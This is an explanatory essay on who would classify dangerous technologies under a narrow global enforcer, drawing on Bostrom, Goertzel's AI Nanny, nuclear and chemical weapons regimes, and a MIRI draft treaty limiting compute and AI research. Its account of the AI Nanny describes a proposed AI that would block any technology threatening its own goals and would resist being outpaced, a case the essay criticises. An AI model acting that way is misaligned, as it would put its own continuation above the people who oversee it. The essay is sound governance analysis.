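# Who decides which new technologies are dangerous under a narrow global enforcer

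## What is a narrow global enforcer, and what would it have to classify?

A narrow global enforcer is a world-level authority whose only task is to block technologies that could cause a catastrophe. It might be an institution, such as an inspectorate that can enter any laboratory in any country, or an AI system. No such authority exists. Philosophers and AI researchers have sketched similar authorities since the early 2000s, and a draft international agreement on superintelligence sets out some of the powers a narrow global enforcer would need. The idea appeals to people who want protection from engineered pandemics or runaway AI but do not want a world government to provide it.

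The nearest established concept is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that almost everyone followed and enforced on everyone else. Bostrom remarks that a machine singleton might be nearly invisible in daily life, acting as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions such as security. He also warns against assuming that every singleton would have the vices of large bureaucracies, such as expanding their own powers, though he thinks some would.

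A narrow enforcer needs supremacy, because a ban that a determined state can ignore protects nobody. It would use that supremacy only to enforce its bans, leaving taxes and borders to governments. Whether it would still count as a singleton depends partly on how the term is defined. An authority strong enough to shut down a weapons laboratory anywhere could probably control much more, and only its mandate (or its programming, if it is a machine) would limit it.

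### The vulnerable world

The case for such an authority also comes largely from Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

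Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has first moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it almost impossible for a small group to do something highly illegal. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, with many actors largely self-interested and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

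Devastation means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. For comparison, Bostrom notes that the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and that world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. He set the bar below extinction because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

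He uses "technology" very broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs, ideologies and memes as well as machines. One of his imagined black balls is a cryptoeconomic design that lets criminal enterprises grow too powerful for states to subdue. Anyone searching for black balls under this definition would have to look well outside laboratories.

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types, numbered 1, 2a, 2b and 0. He built the typology to analyse risk, but it also works as a list of what a classifier would have to find out for each type.

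Type 1 is "easy nukes", as in a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. How easy a technology must be to misuse before it counts as Type 1 depends on how much harm each misuse does. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people work for a year. In one they make a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons, and civilization may well cope. In the other they make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, and civilization probably falls within a few years. Only the pathogen clearly qualifies, though the effort is the same. A classifier would therefore have to estimate skill, time and death toll together, and guess how many people would be willing to try.

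Type 2a, "safe first strike", covers technologies that give powerful actors an incentive to strike first. In the Cold War, missile submarines assured each superpower that it could retaliate after an attack. Imagine a technology that makes those submarines easy to track, in a world where missile launches are also hard to detect. Whichever side struck first might then survive largely unharmed, and mutual fear could push both towards war. A tracking method kills nobody by itself, and Bostrom says the scenario would be far less alarming between countries on terms like those of Finland and Sweden. To decide whether such a technology is dangerous, the classifier would therefore have to judge international politics at least as much as engineering.

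In type 2b, "worse global warming", no single actor can do serious damage. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, so that the world faces 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of the roughly three it now expects. Whoever classifies technologies would have to consider what happens when everyone does something slightly harmful. Bostrom guesses that saving less than 1 per cent of annual income might be enough to persuade half the world's population to do it. A car engine would be the same machine in the imagined world as in the real one, so inspecting it would not show whether it was dangerous.

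Type 0 is "surprising strangelets", in which a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and put the chance at negligible, but Bostrom worries that their analysis may have a hidden flaw. He cites the American Castle Bravo test of 1954 as a precedent. Scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. The actual yield was 15 megatons. A classifier would have to judge whether a technology could cause an unforeseen accident, which is hard because a type 0 case is by definition one where well-coordinated people would weigh the evidence and go ahead. An enforcer that relied on the same physics would presumably let them.

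The glass and battery in "easy nukes" are an extreme case of dual-use technology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. A more ordinary example is the DNA synthesizer, which serves medical research but could also help someone make a pathogen. Dual use makes it hard to pursue a narrow aim by narrow means. In Bostrom's story, the American government wants to stop one kind of bomb, but it must either close every university physics department to keep the secret or confiscate glass, batteries and magnets.

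### How narrow are the existing proposals?

Bostrom's own remedy is policing good enough to stop individuals before they act and global governance strong enough to bind states. He is explicit that the hypothesis supports these only in a restricted form. The policing has to suppress activities that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of. The governance has to settle disputes in which failure would devastate civilization, which includes regulating the "deployment of potential black-ball technologies", but it need not make states cooperate on a host of other issues. This is close to a mandate for a narrow enforcer, although he declines to say whether such capacities would be desirable on balance. Under such a mandate, somebody has to decide which technologies are potential black balls.

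In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?*, AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2012) considers giving that job to a mildly superhuman AI with powers of surveillance. It would hold off the Singularity (roughly, the arrival of dramatically superhuman AI) either permanently or until people know how to bring it about well. He suggests humanity may come to want this AI Nanny as protection against AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

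An earlier essay, Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), describes the machine in more detail. It starts from Ray Kurzweil's proposal of "fine-grained relinquishment", which means giving up selected dangerous technologies and keeping the rest. Kurzweil concedes that the hardest issue is how narrowly to select those technologies. Goertzel doubts that anyone could guide or enforce such a policy without an AI Nanny, since regulators are too slow. His Nanny has worldwide surveillance, a large force of robots and a set of preprogrammed goals. It must not alter those goals or rapidly raise its own intelligence. It must help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It must also prevent the development of any technology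 that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.

That wording makes the AI Nanny much broader than a narrow enforcer. A technology counts as dangerous if it threatens the Nanny's programme, even if it couldn't cause a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale. A new plague would qualify because it would interfere with abolishing disease. It seems a reliable way of hiding from the Nanny's sensors would too, even if it never hurt anyone. Goertzel recommends patience even if researchers work out how to build a safe superhuman AI only 20 years into the Nanny's term and have to wait another 180.

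He says less about how the Nanny would recognize a dangerous technology. To the objection that it might not recognize a rival smarter than itself in time, he replies that it would be much smarter than people, and he compares it to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. This reply relies on the machine's intelligence and gives no test that it would apply. He admits that nobody can specify its goals perfectly. He adds a goal of staying open-minded about whether it has misread the others, but notes that it could misread that one too. He answers only "Oops" to the question of what happens if somebody notices a fatal flaw in the whole approach just after launch.

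The Sysop is an older, related idea. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) describes it as a superintelligent AI that would run all the matter in the Solar System like an operating system. It would grant any request unless doing so would break its citizenship rules, for instance by killing someone.

### Four acts in one word

When people talk about an authority that "blocks dangerous technologies", they run together four acts that different bodies could perform:

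1. Setting the criterion: laying down what counts as dangerous, as Bostrom does with his 15 per cent.
2. Finding candidates: noticing, among everything that people study and build, the items that might meet the criterion.
3. Deciding: ruling that a particular item does meet it.
4. Enforcing: making people stop.

Bostrom's picture of intensive surveillance, the "High-tech Panopticon", divides finding, deciding and enforcing among different parties. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software does the finding by classifying what the wearer is doing and flagging anything suspicious. A human "freedom officer" then watches the feed and decides on a response, which a drone or a police unit may arrive to enforce. The vignette doesn't explain where the criterion comes from and mentions only "the proscribed activity". The tags monitor people's actions rather than inventions,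 but the same division of labour would apply to a body that reviewed research. The AI Nanny, by contrast, would do all three tasks itself and derive its criterion from its own goals.

A narrow mandate is meant to let the enforcer act only against catastrophic technology. It does much less to limit how the enforcer looks for that technology. In the Panopticon, everybody wears a tag, though the vast majority will never do anything suspicious, because nobody knows in advance who will. Applying the mandate also takes judgement. Two officials could agree that the threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity and still disagree about whether a new way to track submarines crosses it. The classification power is the standing authority to settle such disagreements, and so to decide which research, tools or designs count as dangerous under the mandate.

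The central question is whether a narrow enforcer must keep judging, for as long as people keep inventing, which research directions, dual-use tools and AI designs are dangerous, and if so, whether that amounts to broad control over science and innovation.

People arguing about the Sysop already gave opposite answers. One participant in an archived online thread, *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, objects that the ruling AI would have to become more complex whenever any other system did, to keep ahead of it. It would either have to limit growth, or society would end up inside a system that spends most of its resources monitoring itself. On this view, control spreads because the enforcer has to understand whatever it might need to forbid. A political version of the complaint is older than the Sysop. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen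 bomb in defiance of a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Bostrom quotes its writer, Howard Morland, attacking "the power of a few designated 'experts' to declare some topics off-limits".

The reply in the same Sysop thread is that the guardian would only stop people from using dangerous technologies in certain ways against others, and would not limit how they handle them. A chemist could study whatever she liked, and the guardian would step in when she tried to poison someone. To do this, it would have to tell a poisoning from ordinary chemistry early enough to prevent the poisoning. The writer also sets a low bar for intervention, objecting even to a technological accident that killed 100,000 people, about one ten-thousandth of the death toll in Bostrom's definition.

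## Could the list of dangerous technologies be fixed in advance?

If the founders of a narrow enforcer could write down every dangerous technology on the first day, nobody would need a standing classification power. The enforcer would look for the things on the list and leave everything else alone, like a customs officer with a sheet of prohibited goods. The argument that this can't work has four premises:

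1. The mandate is to block any technology that could cause a catastrophe, including technologies that do not exist yet.
2. Nobody can list a technology that nobody has thought of.
3. People find new routes to known dangers, and a list of the old routes won't cover them.
4. Things that are harmless apart can be dangerous together, and a list of single items won't show which combinations matter.

If all four are true, any list will fall short of the mandate as long as people keep inventing, so somebody has to keep judging what belongs on it. It does not follow that the enforcer has to do the judging.

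### Are the premises true?

The founders could fix the list in advance by narrowing the enforcer's mandate. An authority ordered only to stop people from synthesizing smallpox would need a list with one item. But it would be useless against a civilization-destroying technology that nobody has discovered yet, which Bostrom calls a "black ball". Anyone who wants an enforcer for Bostrom's reasons therefore needs the broader mandate.

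The enforcer's founders could not name technologies that are still unknown, but they could describe some of them. A treaty could ban any pathogen able to kill 15 per cent of humanity, which would cover one first made in 2090 without the founders having to predict it. Their successors would still have to estimate how many people the new pathogen could kill.

Bostrom gives laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium, as an example of a new route to an old danger. He wants to discourage research into it because any method of making weapons-grade material with less energy or a smaller plant would weaken an important barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for this. The law could partly solve the problem by banning the production of weapons-grade uranium by any method, so that new methods would be illegal as soon as someone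 invented them. Inspectors would still have trouble detecting them, since they would have been looking for large buildings that use a lot of electricity.

Dangerous combinations of technologies are harder to list in advance than single technologies. Binary chemical weapons, for example, produce a toxic chemical by bringing two or more components together. Lawyers can write rules for these weapons because chemists already know what the mixture will make. Nobody knows this about most possible combinations of tools and discoveries. A thousand individually harmless items can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Those numbers exaggerate the work, because an expert could dismiss most of the groups in bulk. But the founders would have to be right about every group they dismissed, including those that contain things not yet invented.

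The premises mostly hold, though good drafting weakens two of them. A list that names products and effects will last longer than one that names methods.

### Hobbes and the missing premise

In the oldest form of the argument, Thomas Hobbes derives the censorship of books from a sovereign's mandate to prevent civil war. Chapter 18 of his *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after the English Civil War, sets out the powers people must give a ruler or assembly if they want it to keep the peace. His main principle is that "whosoever has right to the end has right to the means". He concludes that the sovereign must judge what serves peace and what hinders it, and may do whatever seems necessary, including acting beforehand to prevent trouble. Because people act on their opinions, the sovereign must also judge which doctrines threaten the peace, who may speak to crowds, and who will examine books before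 publication.

Someone who fears a narrow enforcer can make the same argument, replacing peace with survival and doctrine with research. They could even keep doctrine, because Bostrom defines technology broadly enough to count ideologies and memes as possible black balls.

Hobbes is right that whoever has to prevent something needs a way to tell what would bring it about, and that somebody has to use judgement where no existing rule settles a case. But his conclusion that the sovereign must be the one to judge doesn't follow. A night watchman doesn't get to decide what the tenants may keep in their rooms just because his job is to prevent fires. The landlord or the city can decide that, and the watchman can act on their decision. An argument for giving the watchman that decision must also show that nobody else can make it.

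Hobbes tries to supply the missing premise. If some subjects accuse the sovereign of breaking the terms of his appointment and others deny it, there is "no judge to decide the controversy", and they go back to fighting. He also argues that the main powers of government are useless without one another. A sovereign who gives away the army can't carry out the courts' judgments, and one who gives away the power to raise money can't keep an army. Hobbes allows a sovereign to hand over a few lesser powers, such as minting coins and managing the estates of infant heirs, but not the essential ones, which include taxation, war and the rules of property. If he is right that the essential powers can't be separated, a narrow enforcer is impossible, because it would need most of the powers of a government to do its one job.

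Hobbes's evidence is mainly the English Civil War, which he blames on the belief that King, Lords and Commons shared these powers. Many countries have since divided them without collapsing, so it is hard to accept that they can never be separated. A defender of the argument would need a reason why only the enforcer could classify technology. One possible reason is speed. Another is that if the enforcer were an AI system much more capable than any human reviewer, people might be unable to check its judgements or replace them with their own. Neither reason necessarily applies to an international inspectorate.

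### A fixed list for nuclear energy

American officials tried to draw a line between dangerous and safe technology in 1946. The State Department published the result as *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* after Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, who led the consultants. The report proposed giving an international agency a monopoly on the dangerous activities and leaving the safe ones open to countries and private firms as well. One chapter is titled "The Problem Has Definable Boundaries".

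They had practical reasons to keep the dangerous category small. They wrote that a monopoly of the whole field would be "hard to live under" and would encourage suspicion and deceit until people stopped supporting it. They also hoped that scientists working outside the agency would keep the agency from becoming insular.

Their test starts from the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw materials, turning them into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and making weapons from the result. An activity is dangerous if it offers a solution to any of these problems, either as it stands or after "subtle alterations". Uranium mining therefore counts as dangerous, although a mine alone cannot produce a bomb. An activity is safe if, with minimal supervision, it is physically incapable of contributing to a weapon, whatever its operators want. Amounts of material far too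 small for a bomb need not count as dangerous.

The committee classed these activities as dangerous: prospecting for uranium, mining and refining it (and, to a lesser extent, thorium), enriching uranium-235 "by any methods now known to us", running the reactors and separation plants that make plutonium, and researching atomic explosives. The clearest example of a safe activity was using radioactive tracers in medicine and science. Small research reactors were also safe if they ran on "denatured" fuel, which was adulterated so that it would not readily make a bomb. The committee was less comfortable with large power reactors running on the same fuel, but called them safe provided that somebody supervised their design, construction and operation. It estimated that a country which seized the fuel from one might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Safe reactors also needed fuel from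 dangerous ones, so about half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly.

The committee wrote that the line "will not stay fixed", and that an agency unqualified to re-examine it could not deserve confidence. For example, removing the adulterant from denatured fuel was difficult in 1946, but the members could imagine developments that would change this. Outsiders would have found it difficult to re-examine the line because the technical facts were secret. A group of experts explained that this secrecy was necessary in a follow-up statement on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, in which they tried to correct public misunderstandings about how much safety denaturing gave.

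If the list had been frozen in 1946, a literal reader would have allowed laser separation, which was not among the enrichment methods "now known" because nobody built a laser until 1960. The committee's general test would have caught it, because the method plainly helps to produce uranium-235. Unlike the list, though, the test needs someone to apply it to each new case.

Nuclear energy was also a favourable case for listing the dangers in advance. Bomb-makers needed scarce materials and, at the time, enormous plants, and the physicists who drew the line between dangerous and safe activities had just built the bomb. That line still moved, and it would be surprising if one in biology did not, since the materials there are cheap and many more people work with them.

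A fixed list would remove the power to decide which technologies count as dangerous. Inspectors would still have to decide whether a particular building was a separation plant, which could be hard if its owners had disguised it, but nobody would have to decide whether separation plants belonged on the list. Some governments might prefer a fixed list because nothing could be added to it, but they would have to accept that it would omit any new danger invented later.

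The committee also gives some support to Hobbes's missing premise. It wanted the agency to develop nuclear energy as well as police it, because an agency that did its own research would understand the field well enough to detect misuse. On this view, the enforcer needs expert judgement even if another body has the final say.

### Giving up research

Since the trouble comes from continuing invention, one could in principle stop inventing. Bostrom calls a general halt "exceedingly unpromising". Because he defines technology broadly, it would mean ending almost all inventive activity everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that if it did succeed, the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. A halt would at least remove most of the need to classify technologies, since the authority would only have to recognize that something was new.

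He is much friendlier to limited relinquishment, in which people give up only especially dangerous lines of research. Besides laser isotope separation, he mentions bioweapons and any form of geoengineering that would let one individual drastically change the Earth's climate. Such relinquishment is part of what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. The order can matter even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, because a defence is more useful if it comes before the weapon. He does not think this is enough when a danger persists for a long time or destruction stays easier than defence.

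Limited relinquishment requires someone to decide which research to give up. Bostrom admits that this approach makes no sense in his original picture of the urn, where the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. He therefore supposes that the balls have different textures correlated with their colours, so that someone feeling around in the urn gets a clue before pulling a ball out. He also imagines elastic bands between some of the balls, so that one invention drags others along with it. The decision-maker has to interpret these clues, and Bostrom calls doing so correctly a difficult strategic task.

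### A map of possible technologies

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, thinks people could do far better than feel the balls in Bostrom's urn for texture. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), he criticizes Bostrom for treating invention as a lottery and then relying on surveillance and policing to deal with the results. He would find the black balls, which stand for the dangerous technologies, and leave them in the urn. To do this, he would map possible technologies and their prerequisites, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and study each branch for risks to civilization. He thinks the map would be worth having even without the further step of banning the dangerous branches.

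Ćirković makes fun of Bostrom's pessimism with a story about his car, which broke down that morning. Car repair, stated as a general problem, also looks exceedingly unpromising, since a car has tens of thousands of parts and he has no idea which of them failed. Yet he simply goes to a mechanic, rather than replacing every part or having the manufacturer monitor them all. A good mechanic works from a simplified mental map of which groups of parts do what and which ones tend to fail, without having memorized every part. Ćirković thinks technology must always be mappable in this way, because engineers develop new technologies in explicable steps from existing or nearby ones. For technologies further off, he points to exploratory engineering, which tries to work out what known physics permits and what people could plausibly build.

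The mechanic analogy is a good answer to the claim that a map must include every detail, but it is less helpful for identifying dangers. A mechanic works on a finished machine that other people designed, and learns which parts fail from thousands of similar cars that have already failed. Humanity has no collection of destroyed civilizations to learn from, and it keeps inventing new technologies while trying to work out which ones are dangerous.

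Ćirković considers a version of this objection. A critic could say that the space of possible technologies is too complex to map, and that a technology nobody has predicted probably has only weak links to existing knowledge. The worst threats might also work through society rather than an explosion, as in his example of advanced neurotechnology that distorts public debate across the world. He replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars, and Orville Wright said no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concedes that such examples don't prove that mapping is possible, but says they put the burden of proof on the sceptic.

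That seems fair if the question is whether to fund some mapping. But if the founders of an enforcer want to rely on the map as a complete list, the people exposed to any gap in it would be entitled to ask for proof that there are none. Gaps are most likely where technologies combine in unforeseen ways. Ćirković says that the long-run effects of technology usually come from feedback and synergy between branches of the tree. He expects mapping to make those effects easier to understand, but he gives no method for finding all of them in advance, and he allows that the map might contain probabilities. Someone would then have to decide how large a probability justifies a ban, and revise the map when an invention appeared where the map had not predicted it. Mapping would move much of the judging to an earlier date and give it to the people who draw the map. That could be an improvement, because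 they would have more time, but they would still have to make new judgments after the map was drawn.

### A ban on purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans chemical weapons without listing them. Under its general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. According to the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

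As the United Kingdom explained in *The Comprehensive Nature of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), the negotiators wanted to cover weapons that did not exist yet, and feared that a definition based on chemical structure would become obsolete. They also wanted to leave legitimate users of dual-use chemicals alone. Inspectors use the treaty's schedules of named chemicals to decide where to look, but the ban is not limited to those chemicals.

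The chemical weapons ban deals well with the argument's technical premises. It covers poisons that nobody has invented yet and known poisons made by new methods. It also covers the ingredients. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon* explains that each component of a chemical weapon counts as a weapon, even if its owner stores it apart from the others.

However, somebody now has to judge intentions. Chlorine is a useful industrial chemical and was also one of the first chemical weapons, and no laboratory test can show what the owner of a tank of it plans to do. The rule about types and quantities helps, because a state that says it needs a chemical for research would have to explain why it holds several hundred tonnes. India's NACWC writes in *Fundamental Provisions* that this objective element protects against abuse of the part of the definition that depends on intent.

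A dispute over law enforcement shows how much judgement the criterion still needs. Police may legally use tear gas. Some states worried that others might develop aerosols that act on the central nervous system, which can knock people out, and claim that these were for the police too. The treaty's member states decided in the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) that such use is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. They relied on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which had found that these chemicals can have a very low safety margin when used as aerosols, partly because they spread unevenly and people react to them differently. The board also noted that police use had already caused deaths.

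The vote was 85 to 10, according to the US State Department as reported in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. Russia voted against. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the decision didn't specify which chemicals it covered, and that about 10,000 such substances were used in farming, pharmaceuticals and other fields. He was right that it contains no list, but it concerns one way of using these chemicals and contains nothing against using them in medicine or farming, so the number is less alarming than it sounds.

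Although their task was to judge a purpose, the states had to consider how a class of substances behaves in the air and in the body. They acknowledged that their decision depended on current science and asked the board to keep reviewing it. The purpose-based ban meant they didn't have to assess thousands of chemicals one at a time, but 24 years after the treaty came into force, they still had to decide what one of its permitted purposes meant.

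A more serious problem with extending this rule to catastrophic technology in general is that it works only against people who mean harm, or who at least mean to use a poison as a poison. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" case, the physicists only intend to do research, and in "worse global warming" the drivers only intend to get to work. A laboratory that loses control of a powerful AI system may have wanted only to cure diseases. To cover these cases, the authority would have to judge what a technology might do despite everyone's good intentions, so it would again have to decide which technologies are dangerous.

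Of these options, only a frozen list and a general halt to invention remove the need to keep classifying technologies, and neither is a sensible way to carry out the mandate. A map leaves the judgement to the mapmakers, and a purpose-based ban leaves it to whoever decides which purposes are legitimate. Somebody must therefore keep judging if an enforcer is supposed to stop new dangers. But the enforcer doesn't have to be the judge, at least if it is an institution. In 2021, governments did the judging, voting on the advice of scientists who had no power to enforce anything.

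## What classification powers does a drafted agreement on superintelligence give?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a classification power clause by clause, for a single technology. The proposed treaty is meant to stop anyone from building an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do it safely, which the four authors think could take decades. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which expects a superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

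No state has adopted the draft. In the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote that the political will for the agreement did not exist. In its shorter *Summary* from May 2026, however, MIRI argues that many policies look politically hopeless until shortly before governments adopt them. It imagines the United States and China starting with smaller steps, such as tracking AI chips and warning each other of large training runs, and negotiating limits on research later.

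The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues concerns only superintelligence, but somebody still has to decide which activities it forbids. They define a superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a new system meets that definition, so the treaty forbids activities that lead towards superintelligence, and somebody must judge which ones do. An authority told only to stop people from synthesizing smallpox would not need this classification power, because smallpox exists and a laboratory can identify it.

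### Who decides what

The enforcer in the draft is a coalition of countries with two joint bodies. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, sets policy. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General whom the Council appoints and can recall, maintains the technical rules. The member countries do most of the enforcing. They punish researchers who break the rules, and as a last resort they may sabotage or bomb a data centre in any country to stop someone from building a superintelligence.

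The simplest rules limit the compute used in training, the process of adjusting an AI model's internal numbers until the model performs well. Compute is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Countries must forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. They must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and get permission for them, but smaller runs require neither. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty.

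Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that year, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and would have been illegal under the agreement. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use compute as a proxy.

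A developer who wants to train a model in the middle band, between 10²² and 10²⁴, must hand over all the code and give the Technical Body's staff supervised access to the data. An American and a Chinese inspector must then both approve the run in writing, at the site. They check that the code uses only techniques on the Technical Body's whitelist. At this scale, a new technique is therefore forbidden until the Technical Body approves it, even if nobody has reason to think it dangerous. The whitelist also helps inspectors catch illegal research, because they would treat an unfamiliar method in the code as evidence that someone had been doing research the treaty restricts.

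Article VIII contains the rules on research. Its stated purpose is to restrict only work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI systems, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed;
- ways of spreading training over many places that would let someone build a superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get around the compute limits;
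- advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The Technical Body's Research Controls division, to which every member country sends a representative, sorts all restricted research into "controlled" and "banned". Countries must monitor controlled research and open it to the division for review. They must prevent banned research, and may not fund it, teach it, publish it or help others do it. The division interprets the boundaries and answers researchers' questions about them. It may also change the boundary between controlled and banned research, and the definition of restricted research. It would therefore both set the criterion and apply it, while national governments would punish violations.

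The division cannot fundamentally change the purpose of an article without a formal amendment. It could add a new family of algorithms to the restricted list, for example, but could not start restricting research on pesticides. The draft gives no test for deciding whether less clear-cut changes are fundamental. A government that objects can take the dispute to the Executive Council. Researchers can ask the division to reconsider a boundary, but they have no right of appeal if it refuses.

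Article II also reduces the need to judge intentions, a difficulty with bans based on purpose. If AI development breaks the training limits without the Technical Body's explicit authorization, everyone must assume that its aim is superintelligence. A company that secretly trained an enormous weather model would count as trying to build a superintelligence, and Article II provides no way to rebut the assumption. The assumption matters because the draft allows military action only against activities "aimed at" developing or deploying a superintelligence. But it applies only to breaches of the training limits. To use force against a mathematician working on a banned algorithm with pen and paper, a government would still need credible evidence of her aim.

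### How the definition can change

The draft agreement leaves unclear which procedure the Technical Body must follow to change the definition of restricted research. Article VIII refers to the process in Article III. Article III lets the Technical Body propose changes to the technical definitions behind six other articles, but does not list Article VIII among them. Article XIV, on revising the treaty, gives the same six articles as examples of what the Technical Body may change. Of the procedures in Article III, only the one for emergencies mentions the boundaries of restricted research.

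A lawyer could argue from this that the Technical Body can make only temporary changes to the definition, and that a lasting change needs a formal amendment. Scher and colleagues probably didn't intend this. Article VIII plainly gives the power to modify the definition, and their notes on Article XIII describe changing it through the mechanisms of Article III. An earlier version of the treaty also included Article VIII in both lists. The omission looks like a drafting mistake, but in a real treaty, a government could use it to contest a new restriction it disliked.

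Under the ordinary procedure, the Technical Body's change stands unless the United States or China vetoes it. An amendment takes effect only if both agree. Other countries have no vote in either case, though they can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. They also have representatives in the Research Controls division, but the draft doesn't explain how those representatives would reach a decision.

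Under the draft agreement, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size at which a chip cluster must be monitored, or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. These emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them. The Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China can end a change by withholding its approval.

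The thirty-day limit on emergency restrictions is a safeguard against temporary rules becoming permanent, but nothing in the emergency clause prevents the Director-General from issuing the same restriction again on the thirty-first day. Each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, presumably including a reissued restriction, and the two members together could dismiss the Director-General. A laboratory in Brazil would depend on one of them to intervene.

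### Why a limit on compute leads to a limit on research

The agreement could have avoided most of these difficulties by limiting compute and leaving research alone. The paper that proposes it argues that this would not work for long, because a model's capabilities depend on its algorithms as well as its training compute. It cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve.

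If that continues, a run of C FLOP t years into the treaty will achieve what takes C × 3ᵗ FLOP at the start. After five years, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, since 3⁵ is 243. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained only about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4. A developer could therefore obey the treaty and still build models far more capable than those it was meant to rule out.

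The Technical Body could respond by lowering the limits. To keep capabilities level for five years, it would have to reduce the 10²⁴ limit to about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the amount the present draft lets anyone use without permission. It would also have to keep reducing the number of chips that people may own without monitoring, from the equivalent of 16 H100s in the draft to about five after a year and one after two and a half years. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit would fall to the level of ordinary computers one or two years later. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so. They would rather restrict AI research.

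The threefold rate is only one estimate, and the result is very sensitive to the rate used. The other rates in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Starting-year equivalent of a 10²⁴ run after five years | Time until a 10²² run matches a starting-year 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 11.4 years |
| 3-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 years |
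| 6-fold | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁹ | 2 years |

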